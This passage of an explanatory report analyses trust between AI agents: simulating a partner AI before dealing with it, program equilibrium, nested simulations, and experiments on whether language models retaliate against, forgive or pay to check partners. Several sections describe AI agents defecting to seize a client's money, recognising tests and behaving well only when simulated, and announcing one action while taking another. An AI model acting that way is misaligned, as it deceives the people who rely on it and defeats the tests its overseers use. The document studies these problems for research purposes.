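| **Alice trusts the AI** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble earns more by making it defect. She expects this and walks out, and both get nothing.

### The $7,000 simulation

Now suppose Bobble shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run a copy of the AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and learn what it will do. If she does, she trusts the AI only when the copy cooperates.

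In equilibrium, Alice randomizes over whether to simulate and Bobble randomizes over whether its AI cooperates, each with probabilities that leave the other with no reason to prefer one option. If Alice always simulated and the AI always cooperated, she would be paying $7,000 to learn something she already knew, so she would do better not to simulate. But if she never simulated, Bobble would make the AI defect.

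Let q be the probability that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects

- 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q if she trusts the AI blindly, and
- 25(1 − q) − 7 = 18 − 25q if she simulates it first.

These are equal when 100q = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Either option is then worth 16.25 to Alice, which is better than walking out.

Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly. A cooperative AI earns Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates it. A defecting AI earns Bobble 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, or 150t on average. The two average payoffs are equal when t = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

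The AI therefore cooperates in 93% of cases, and the deal goes well. In 5.8% of cases, Alice's simulation shows that the AI would defect, so she walks away and loses only the $7,000. In the remaining 1.2%, she trusts a defector without simulating it and loses her savings. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas neither would gain anything without simulation.

In a second equilibrium, no deal happens. If the AI defects at least 72% of the time, simulating it is not worth $7,000 to Alice because she would so rarely find it cooperative. She walks away without simulating, so Bobble has nothing to gain by making the AI more honest. Simulation therefore makes the deal possible but does not guarantee it. Both sides do better in the first equilibrium, so they have a reason to agree on it if they can talk beforehand.

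The same calculation works for a single exchange with the payoffs from earlier sections, provided the agent can refuse to deal and get 0. If a simulation lowers the agent's payoff by s, the partner defects with probability s, the agent simulates half the time, and the agent earns 1 − 2s on average. At s = 0.05 it earns 0.90. At s = 0.25 it earns 0.50, whereas two TUC players earn 0.926 per round when a check lowers the payoff by the same amount. Simulation does as well as a long relationship only if s is small, but an agent can use it on a partner it has never met.

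### What happens when simulation gets cheaper

The value of a simulation's information is the most Alice could expect if she knew the AI's action before choosing, minus the most she could expect without knowing it. With a 7% chance of defection, that is 23.25 − 16.25 = 7, exactly the cost of the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this value equals the cost in any equilibrium where a player simulates sometimes but not always. If the information were worth more than it cost, the player would always simulate, and if it were worth less, the player would never simulate.

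One might expect a lower price to make Alice simulate more often. It doesn't:

| Cost of a simulation | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice's simulation rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble doesn't bear the cost of simulation, so this rate doesn't depend on it. (The lowest checking rate that deters a trusted partner didn't depend on the cost of a check for the same reason.) The cost does affect Alice, so when it changes, Bobble's behavior has to change to keep her indifferent. Kovařík and colleagues show that, in general, a small change in the cost leaves the simulating player's strategy unchanged and changes the other player's strategy in proportion, except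 at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes form.

In this game, if simulating Bobble's AI costs more than $20,000, Alice never simulates it and there is no deal. Below $20,000, Bobble earns the same at every price, so it has a reason to bring the price below that threshold but no reason to lower it further. Alice would simulate more often if Bobble had more to gain by defecting. If that gain were $300,000 instead of $150,000, she would trust Bobble without simulating only one time in twelve.

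### Deals that simulation spoils

Alice and Bobble fail to make a deal only because Bobble can't credibly promise that its AI will cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues define a class of such games, in which both players would gain if one of them could commit to an action in advance. They prove that in these games, apart from some with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it, as long as simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

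In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the player that does it. In some other games, simulation can harm that player, even if it is free and voluntary, because a partner that expects to be simulated can commit to a tough position. In one of the paper's examples, the simulating player gets 2 without simulation. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the partner picks a less generous action, the simulating player sees this, and its best reply earns only 1.

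Simulation can leave both sides worse off when cooperation depends on keeping a secret. Suppose one party proposes a startup that would earn each of them 100, and the other would keep its share in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first party won't try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail, so they work together and nobody steals. But if the first party could cheaply simulate how the second chooses a password, it would learn the password and take the money, ending up with 200. The second party expects this and declines the project, so both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

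### An AI that recognizes the simulation

Alice's simulation is useful only if the AI can't tell it is being simulated, or can't act on that knowledge. Current models often suspect a test. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

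The deal can fail even if the AI recognizes only a small fraction of simulations, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose the AI recognizes a fraction d of simulations, never mistakes a real deal for one, and cooperates only when it recognizes a simulation. Even if Alice simulates every time, this AI passes with probability d and then takes $150,000, so it earns Bobble $150,000 × d on average. An honest AI earns $25,000. If d is more than one in six, defecting earns more than honesty however often Alice simulates, and she is better off walking out. Making the simulation cheaper doesn't raise that limit. If d is one in ten, the deal is still possible, but Alice has to simulate about 93% of the time, compared with 83% when the AI can't recognize simulations.

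How well a simulation predicts an AI's behavior in a real deal depends on whether the AI can tell the two apart, not on how often it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in most simulations and equally often in real deals, and behaves well whenever it suspects one, it will behave well in most real deals too.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a more general version of this point. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, inspection doesn't change the set of outcomes of equilibria without randomizing. Testing on a known set of inputs has this weakness, because a program can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter opportunism only if the program can't distinguish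 real inputs from test inputs.

Alice also has to know that the program she simulated is the one that will manage her money. Bobble could give her fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. Attestation can help, subject to the gaps described earlier. Bobble also has to be willing to show its code, which may expose trade secrets.

### Random choices that a simulation can't predict

Kovařík and colleagues assumed that a simulation reveals the exact action the AI will take, even if the AI chooses at random. But a real AI might use randomness that nobody can reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if the simulation reveals only the probability of each action.

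In the simple trust game, simulation then becomes useless. Bobble could submit an AI that cooperates just over 80% of the time. Once Alice has simulated it, she can't recover the $7,000, and trusting the AI has a slightly positive expected value, since she would break even at exactly 80% (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, in thousands of dollars). So she trusts it, and Bobble earns about $50,000 on average, twice what an honest AI would bring in. But Alice can foresee that she would end up almost $7,000 worse off, so she never pays for the simulation, and the deal falls through as before. The paper proves a similar result for any game in which the AI sees the other player's move before acting.

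Simulation helps again if Alice can limit what she puts at risk. In the paper's example, full trust earns each side $20,000 if the AI cooperates and costs the client $100,000 if it defects. Partial trust earns each side $10,000 and puts only $25,000 at risk, and the AI can't tell which the client has chosen. If the owner lets the AI's cooperation rate fall below about 88%, a client who simulates will switch from full trust to partial trust, which leaves the owner worse off. At 88%, the client still expects to gain about $5,900, some of which can pay for a simulation.

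When a simulation costs $2,000, the owner in equilibrium submits the 88% cooperator 92% of the time and an AI that always defects the other 8%. The client simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. The client gains about $3,400 on average and the owner about $17,200. The client's result is much weaker than Alice's, and it depends on having partial trust as an option between full trust and refusal.

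Unpredictable randomness does solve the password problem. A simulation would show only that the partner picks a password at random, so the money would be safe and the startup could go ahead.

### Programs that read each other

One-sided simulation doesn't help an agent in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so knowing the partner's move never changes the agent's own. Two agents can cooperate in a single round only if each is committed to cooperating when the other does.

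Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) provides such a commitment. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's best-known example, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the running example's payoffs, two CliqueBots earn 1 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then earns at most 0, so neither player would gain by switching.

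CliqueBot is so fragile that one extra space in its partner's code makes it defect. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", instead looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If a short enough proof of it existed, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Since this reasoning can itself be proved, the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

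What an agent does by default, when it finds no proof, matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. CupodBot cooperates in this match and gets −1.

In a third design, proposed by Caspar Oesterheld in 2019, a program simulates its partner and copies the partner's move, much like TFT within a single round. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, so each one cooperates without simulating with some probability g. A partner that always defects then earns 2g on average, so cooperating is better as long as g is below one half. Two of these programs run (1 − g)/g nested simulations on average, which is 99 if g is 1% and slightly more than one if g is just under one half.

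The theory of program equilibrium mostly ignores the computation needed to read and analyze the other program. If that computation lowers a player's payoff, DupocBot and Oesterheld's program have the same problem as TFT, because a player could submit AllC instead and avoid the proof search or simulation. CliqueBot doesn't have this problem, because it defects against AllC and comparing two texts takes almost no computation. In this respect, CliqueBot works like the schemes in which a partner can see and punish a missing check.

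Language models may make these ideas easier to apply to ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses such models as approximate interpreters of a partner's program. But an approximate reading can be wrong, so it doesn't provide DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation. That guarantee matters because in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other, and deceptive strategies emerged along with cooperative ones.

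### Simulations within simulations

Two agents could also jointly watch a simulation of their encounter before they act. A single simulation isn't enough to make them cooperate, because once they have watched it, they know that they are in the real world and that nobody will see their next action before choosing a reply, so both defect.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, solve this by letting the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a small probability, say 1%, that the device running the simulations doesn't run another, so the chain eventually stops. The deepest pair of agents acts first, without having seen anything. Each pair above sees everything below it and then acts. Only the actions of the real pair, at the top, affect anyone's payoff.

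However many simulations an agent has watched, the chance that it is in the real world is 1%. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. With the running payoffs, an agent that defects gains 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, which is 99% likely, the agents above it see the defection and the real pair ends up with 0 instead of 1. The likely loss outweighs the unlikely gain, so the agent cooperates as long as it can't find out for certain whether it is simulated.

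Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to a repeated game in which another round follows with 99% probability. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real encounter to the last. The folk theorem therefore applies, so the equilibria include mutual defection and unfair outcomes as well as cooperation. In one unfair equilibrium, an agent has to let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to avoid the worst equilibria, since an agent would take part only if it expected to gain.

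A known limit on the number of simulations would undo cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that had watched the maximum number of simulations would know that it was real and would defect. The agents one level down would expect this and defect too, and so on down to the lowest level.

The model doesn't charge the agents for simulations. At a 1% refusal rate, the device runs 99 simulations on average, which could cost far more than a single deal is worth. But with the payoffs in the running example, cooperation only needs a refusal rate of at most one half, and at one half the device runs one simulation on average. Because the device runs simulations automatically, an agent can't save money by skipping its share, which it could do with Oesterheld's program.

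Whether agents can be kept uncertain about whether they are being simulated depends on the task. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of two donors who each want to give more if the other does. They could send programs to a trusted third party, which would run the nested simulations on its own computer and donate the amounts that the top-level programs choose. The programs see only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell which level they are on. If the agents instead had to donate from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems, and a capable agent would have many more chances to notice a difference.

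## Whether language-model agents act on a partner's record

Checking or simulating a partner is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. An agent that cooperates whatever happens gains nothing from checking, and any partner that notices can exploit it. Several research groups have tested whether language models respond to what a partner did by having them play repeated games with the partner's past moves written into the prompt. These experiments don't test whether the models would give up any of their payoff to get this information, because the prompt already provides it.

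Researchers can test whether a model acts on its partner's record by comparing how often it cooperates after the partner cooperated with how often it cooperates after the partner defected. For tit-for-tat (TFT), the two rates are 100% and 0%, while for a player that always cooperates (AllC), both are 100%. A model's overall cooperation rate is less useful because two TFT players cooperate in every round, just as two AllC players do.

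With the running payoffs, an agent that retaliates once, as TFT does, must catch at least 51% of defections to deter its partner. For the same reason, the gap between a model's two rates must be at least 51 percentage points to give a partner a reason to cooperate. This assumes that the model reacts only to the last move. If it punishes a defection for more than one round, a smaller gap can be enough.

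### Forgiving and unforgiving models before 2026

Early chat models were lenient. The models in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) rarely defected first. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people in that work's 100-round games and seldom retaliated against partners that defected only occasionally. Such a model would gain little from checking a mostly reliable partner, because it would let the occasional defection pass anyway.

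*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which GPT-4 played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scored 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

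GPT-4 did act on its partner's record here, but it ignored everything after the first defection. If it had needed to pay for checks, they would have been useful only until that defection, as with the grim strategies described earlier.

It isn't clear that GPT-4 was punishing the partner's earlier defection, though, because a player exploiting an unconditional cooperator would have acted the same way in this test. The scripted partner never retaliated, so a player that cooperated in round 1 and then defected nine times earned 90 points, compared with 72 for one that forgave. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, which was the highest-scoring strategy.

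The behavior persisted when the order of the options, their labels and the units of the payoffs changed. However, GPT-4 began to cooperate again when told in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes, and this had more effect than nine rounds of cooperation by its partner.

### How much the partner's last move matters to newer models

The broadest test of newer models is by Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The prompt gave the number of rounds and the full history. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after each kind of move by a partner, across all the cooperation games:

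| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −8 |

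The first five models all exceed the 51 points needed to deter a partner from defecting in the running example. Their cooperation looks conditional, so they could in principle benefit from checks. GPT-5 Nano could not, because it defects whether or not its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after a defection, which rewards partners for defecting.

These gaps may somewhat overstate how much the models respond to their partners. A TFT partner defects only after the model has defected, so a model that keeps defecting regardless of what its partner does will also seem to be responding to it. Partners that follow a preset sequence of moves would avoid this problem, but Affonso's rates combine all types of partner.

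Affonso suggests that the Claude models forgive just often enough to avoid getting stuck in mutual defection. A rate of 4.5% seems too low for that. If two such models were both defecting, about 11 rounds would pass on average before either cooperated, which is longer than the whole game.

The models' behavior in the last round also bears on whether checks are useful. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, so nothing it could have learned about round 9 would have changed its last move. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, which Affonso interprets as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that it ignored the approaching end and kept responding to its partners. At the rates in the table, it would cooperate 57% of the time if 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9.

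Models also write conditional strategies when asked to plan their play in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the cooperative strategies that Claude 4.6 wrote cooperated with one another 99% of the time. When they played its aggressive strategies, they cooperated 29.8% of the time and the aggressive strategies 29.7%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the corresponding rates were 2.6% and 2.5%. Strategies like tit-for-tat would produce this pattern.

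### The same models in single and repeated games

A model that cooperated out of habit would do so even in a game played only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The prompts used neutral labels for the actions and told each model to maximize its own points.

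The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the repeated version, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so a game lasted five rounds on average, and they saw the last three rounds. In the reputation versions, players changed partners every round and saw what the new partner had done with others. The longer reputation record also showed how those others had behaved. Players could also propose and vote on a mediator that would act for them, or a contract that attached payments to actions.

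The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma only |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 10% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 77% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | 41% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | 36% |
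| Mediator | 70% | 83% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% |

In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. The same models mostly cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so their cooperation there depended at least partly on the partner being able to respond later. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of the single games, and the other models exploited this. It earned 0.72 on average in the single Prisoner's Dilemma, less than the 1 each player earns when both defect.

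Contracts worked best overall, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they did only slightly better than repetition. A contract that pays for cooperation still requires someone to check who cooperated, and in the experiment the software did this at no charge.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. In repeated games, the share of the possible gain that the models achieved rose from 59% to 99%. In single games, it fell from 7% to 2% as users abandoned the more cooperative models.

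In the reputation results, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, as a conditional cooperator should. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This may partly reflect cooperation falling over time, since players lack a record only at the start.

In *CoopEval*'s repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the number of past rounds the models saw (two, three or four) made little difference, as did changing the chance of another round (70%, 80% or 90%). With the game's payoffs, conditional cooperation is worthwhile at any chance above 50%, so a self-interested player would have cooperated at all three values. The similar results at 70%, 80% and 90% therefore don't show that the models ignored the future.

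### Groups that cooperate without responding well

Cooperation among copies of the same model can be especially misleading. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a ten-round game in which six players start with 40 units each. In every round, each player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ends up below the target of 120 units, there is a known probability that everyone loses what they have kept. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

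Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target every time, with nearly every agent giving exactly 2 per round. They did the same when the probability of loss was zero, so the contributions protected nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also contributed at zero risk, but GPT-5.6 Luna did not.

The researchers then placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners always give 0, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always give 4, it will reach the target without the model. In both cases the model does best by giving nothing. The table shows how much the models gave on average. The figures in brackets show how much of that they gave after the outcome was certain.

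| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

The study's title is slightly too strong for the first three models. They gave less than an equal share to both kinds of partner and almost completely stopped giving when further contributions were pointless. Some early contributions are also reasonable for a player that doesn't yet know what its partners will do. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%.

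Qwen3-235B also responded to its partners, but it hurt itself by giving about 10 units more when the others gave nothing. Showing it their record made it easier to exploit. Some of the waste may come from arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed every contribution but not the running total.

A model may also understand the information and still not act on it. When asked separately, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually identified which strategy had the higher payoff at a given level of risk, but they contributed about the same at low and high risk. Akata and colleagues saw something similar in a game where the two players do best by taking turns. From round 5 on, GPT-4 correctly predicted that its partner would alternate but kept choosing its own preferred option. It began taking turns only when the prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing its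 own.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open-weight models with people who had played the same networked Prisoner's Dilemma in an earlier experiment. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbors and saw what they had done in the previous round. A player chose one action for all its neighbors, so it couldn't punish one defector without punishing the other three.

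The models' cooperation rates varied widely. Llama 4 came closest to the human players, cooperating 29% of the time compared with their 37%, and its cooperation also fell early and then leveled off. But it responded differently to the share of its neighbors that had just cooperated. When players had just cooperated themselves, Llama 4's probability of cooperating again typically differed from the humans' by about 40 percentage points for the same share of cooperating neighbors. When players had just defected, Llama 4's probability of cooperating changed with that share in the opposite direction from the humans'. Llama 4 therefore reached a similar average by following a different rule, and the usefulness of checking a partner's record would depend on that rule.

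### An agent that believes announcements over records

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a model failing to use a partner's record. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do and acted. They then saw what everyone had done and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The next round's prompt included these ratings.

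In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each agent earns more by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order, but they earn 3 each if all order the cheap meal and 2 each if all order the expensive one.

Five Llama agents nearly always ordered the cheap meal and earned 2.99 each. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent could have earned at least 2 by always ordering the expensive meal. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

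Shi and colleagues explain that Llama treated announcements as commitments. It ordered the cheap meal when the others said they would, even though they ordered the expensive one anyway. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others, earning 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. Costly checks would only lower such an agent's earnings, since it already sees what its partners did and keeps cooperating.

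Claude and GPT-5.2 learned from each other's records, but they did not learn to cooperate. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 because the ratings reflected whether partners did what they announced, not whether they cooperated.

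Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model in Affonso's tests, where it mostly faced one other player. Here it faced four, its prompt was to maximize its outcome, and it ordered the expensive meal. Either difference might explain that choice, so its behavior in one game is weak evidence about its behavior in another.

### Limits of the evidence

Language models' training data contains a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma and TFT. Even when neutral labels hide the game's name, its payoffs are easy to recognize, so a model may be repeating textbook advice that it would not apply to a delivery of software tests. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity helps explain why models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because under repetition the models achieved 89% of the possible gain in the trust game, compared with 77% in the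 Prisoner's Dilemma and only 33% in the public goods game, which is also very well known.

The games were also shorter and simpler than the exchanges that conditional cooperation would have to support. Ten rounds are too few to build a long record, and *CoopEval* showed agents only the last three rounds. The prompts stated which action each partner had taken, but a real agent would often have to decide whether ambiguous work counted as a defection.

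Small changes in wording can have large effects. When Huynh and colleagues removed the moral language from their prompt, most models still contributed at zero risk. When they added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units, though it still gave about 20 at a 10% risk. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that models behaved substantially differently when told that their neighbors were human. The prompt's language can matter too, since in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o players in one type of pairing tended to cooperate more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but didn't do so at scale, and the most capable models played each game only once against each scripted partner.

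Developers have since replaced many of these models, and cooperation can change sharply from one version to the next. In Affonso's tests, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent's record may therefore stop being a good guide to its behavior when its operator upgrades the model, even if the operator does not intend to cheat. A partner that has begun to check less would need to know about the upgrade, but the agent's signature does not reveal it, a problem raised in the objection to ERC-8004.

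## Whether language-model agents check reliable partners less

In the previous section's games, the prompt told each model what its partner had done, so the model never had to decide whether to check. To learn whether a model checks a partner less because of the partner's good record, an experimenter has to charge for the information and count how often the model buys it. Perret and colleagues propose this as a measure of trust for both people and software, using a repeated game in which a player can pay each round to learn what its partner did.

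Asking a model how much it trusts its partner would be easier, but the answers are unreliable. *Building and Measuring Trust* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of trust. Models were easily persuaded to report high trust, possibly because they tend to please, and the different types of measure had either little correlation or a strong negative one.

### The escape-room game

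Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by paid checks in six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Four agents, A, B, C and D, have to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each agent has one arithmetic puzzle, and its answer is one part of the password. An agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answers themselves. In every round it does one of three things:

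- It passes.
- It checks a puzzle by paying one coin to see it and then solving it.
- It volunteers a password, relying on its teammates' answers for the parts it has not solved.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and scores the number it has left if it escapes, or zero if it dies. A check costs one coin, which is a quarter of the highest possible score.

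A, B and C are copies of the model being tested, and D is a script whose answers are right or wrong on a schedule that Chen sets. Nobody tells the agents when D is wrong, so they have to infer it when a check produces a different answer from D's or when a volunteer dies.

Some models are more cautious than others whatever their partners do. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, using at least 50 games per model. The version with memory carried a running summary from one game to the next. It played five series in which D was always right, and ten series of 11 games for each schedule of failures.

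### How much the models cut back

The table shows the average number of checks per game, not counting games in which D was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Reduction | Memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% | 2.2 |
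| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% | 5.2 |

These figures must be totals for the three copies. GPT-5.1 agents kept an average of 3.80 of their four coins when D was always right, which would be impossible if each had bought 0.4 checks. A single Claude Opus 4.6 agent therefore went from about 1.6 checks per game to 0.4.

The four larger models clearly checked less once a partner had a good record. Their reduction was close to that of a TUC player with p = 0.25, which makes 75% fewer checks after the trust threshold. Of the two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how often it checked, and the evidence on GPT-5.4 Mini is unclear because Chen's main table marks its reduction as statistically significant, while the confidence interval in the appendix includes zero.

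It is less clear that the larger models were responding to D. Multiplying each model's checks per game by the share aimed at D gives a rough count of its checks on D. For Claude Opus 4.6, this count fell from about 1.2 without memory to 0.2 with it. But even without memory, GPT-5.1 made only about 0.2 checks on D per game and Gemini 3.1 Pro fewer than 0.1, so nearly all the checks these two models dropped were on copies of themselves. All the models started by checking the first two puzzles, and D always had the fourth.

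Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.2 checks per game when D never failed, and between 2.1 and 2.2 when D failed in game 1, in games 1 and 2, in games 1 to 3, or in games 1 and 5. Only failures in games 4 and 5 raised the number, to 2.9. Most of its reduction in checking may therefore have come from remembering earlier games at all, for instance from having learned a routine for escaping quickly, rather than from D's reliability. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent justified not checking by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in one round, which describes the whole team's routine as much as D's record.

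Chen argues against this kind of explanation by pointing out that checking depended on D's history. This argument is convincing for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which checked far more after a single early failure, and fairly convincing for Claude Opus 4.6. Settling the question for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would require a group that had memory and a partner that kept failing, but D was right in at least eight of the 11 games in every schedule.

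### Whom the models check after a failure

A TUC player keeps a record of one partner and checks that partner more after finding a defection. In a team, an agent also has to decide whom to suspect. The table gives the share of its checks that each model aimed at D.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7% | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 0% | 28% |
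| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 24% | 22% |

After one failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D. The two Claude models spread theirs across the team, including teammates that had never made a mistake. Chen compares this to collective punishment, because one unreliable member leads to more checking of the whole team.

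A more charitable reading is that it makes sense to check everyone until the evidence points to one agent, because when a volunteer dies, the survivors know that some part of the password was wrong but not which part. When D failed in both of the first two games, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 53% of its checks at D and Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57%. Both models can therefore single out a culprit, but they seem to need more evidence than GPT-5.1 does.

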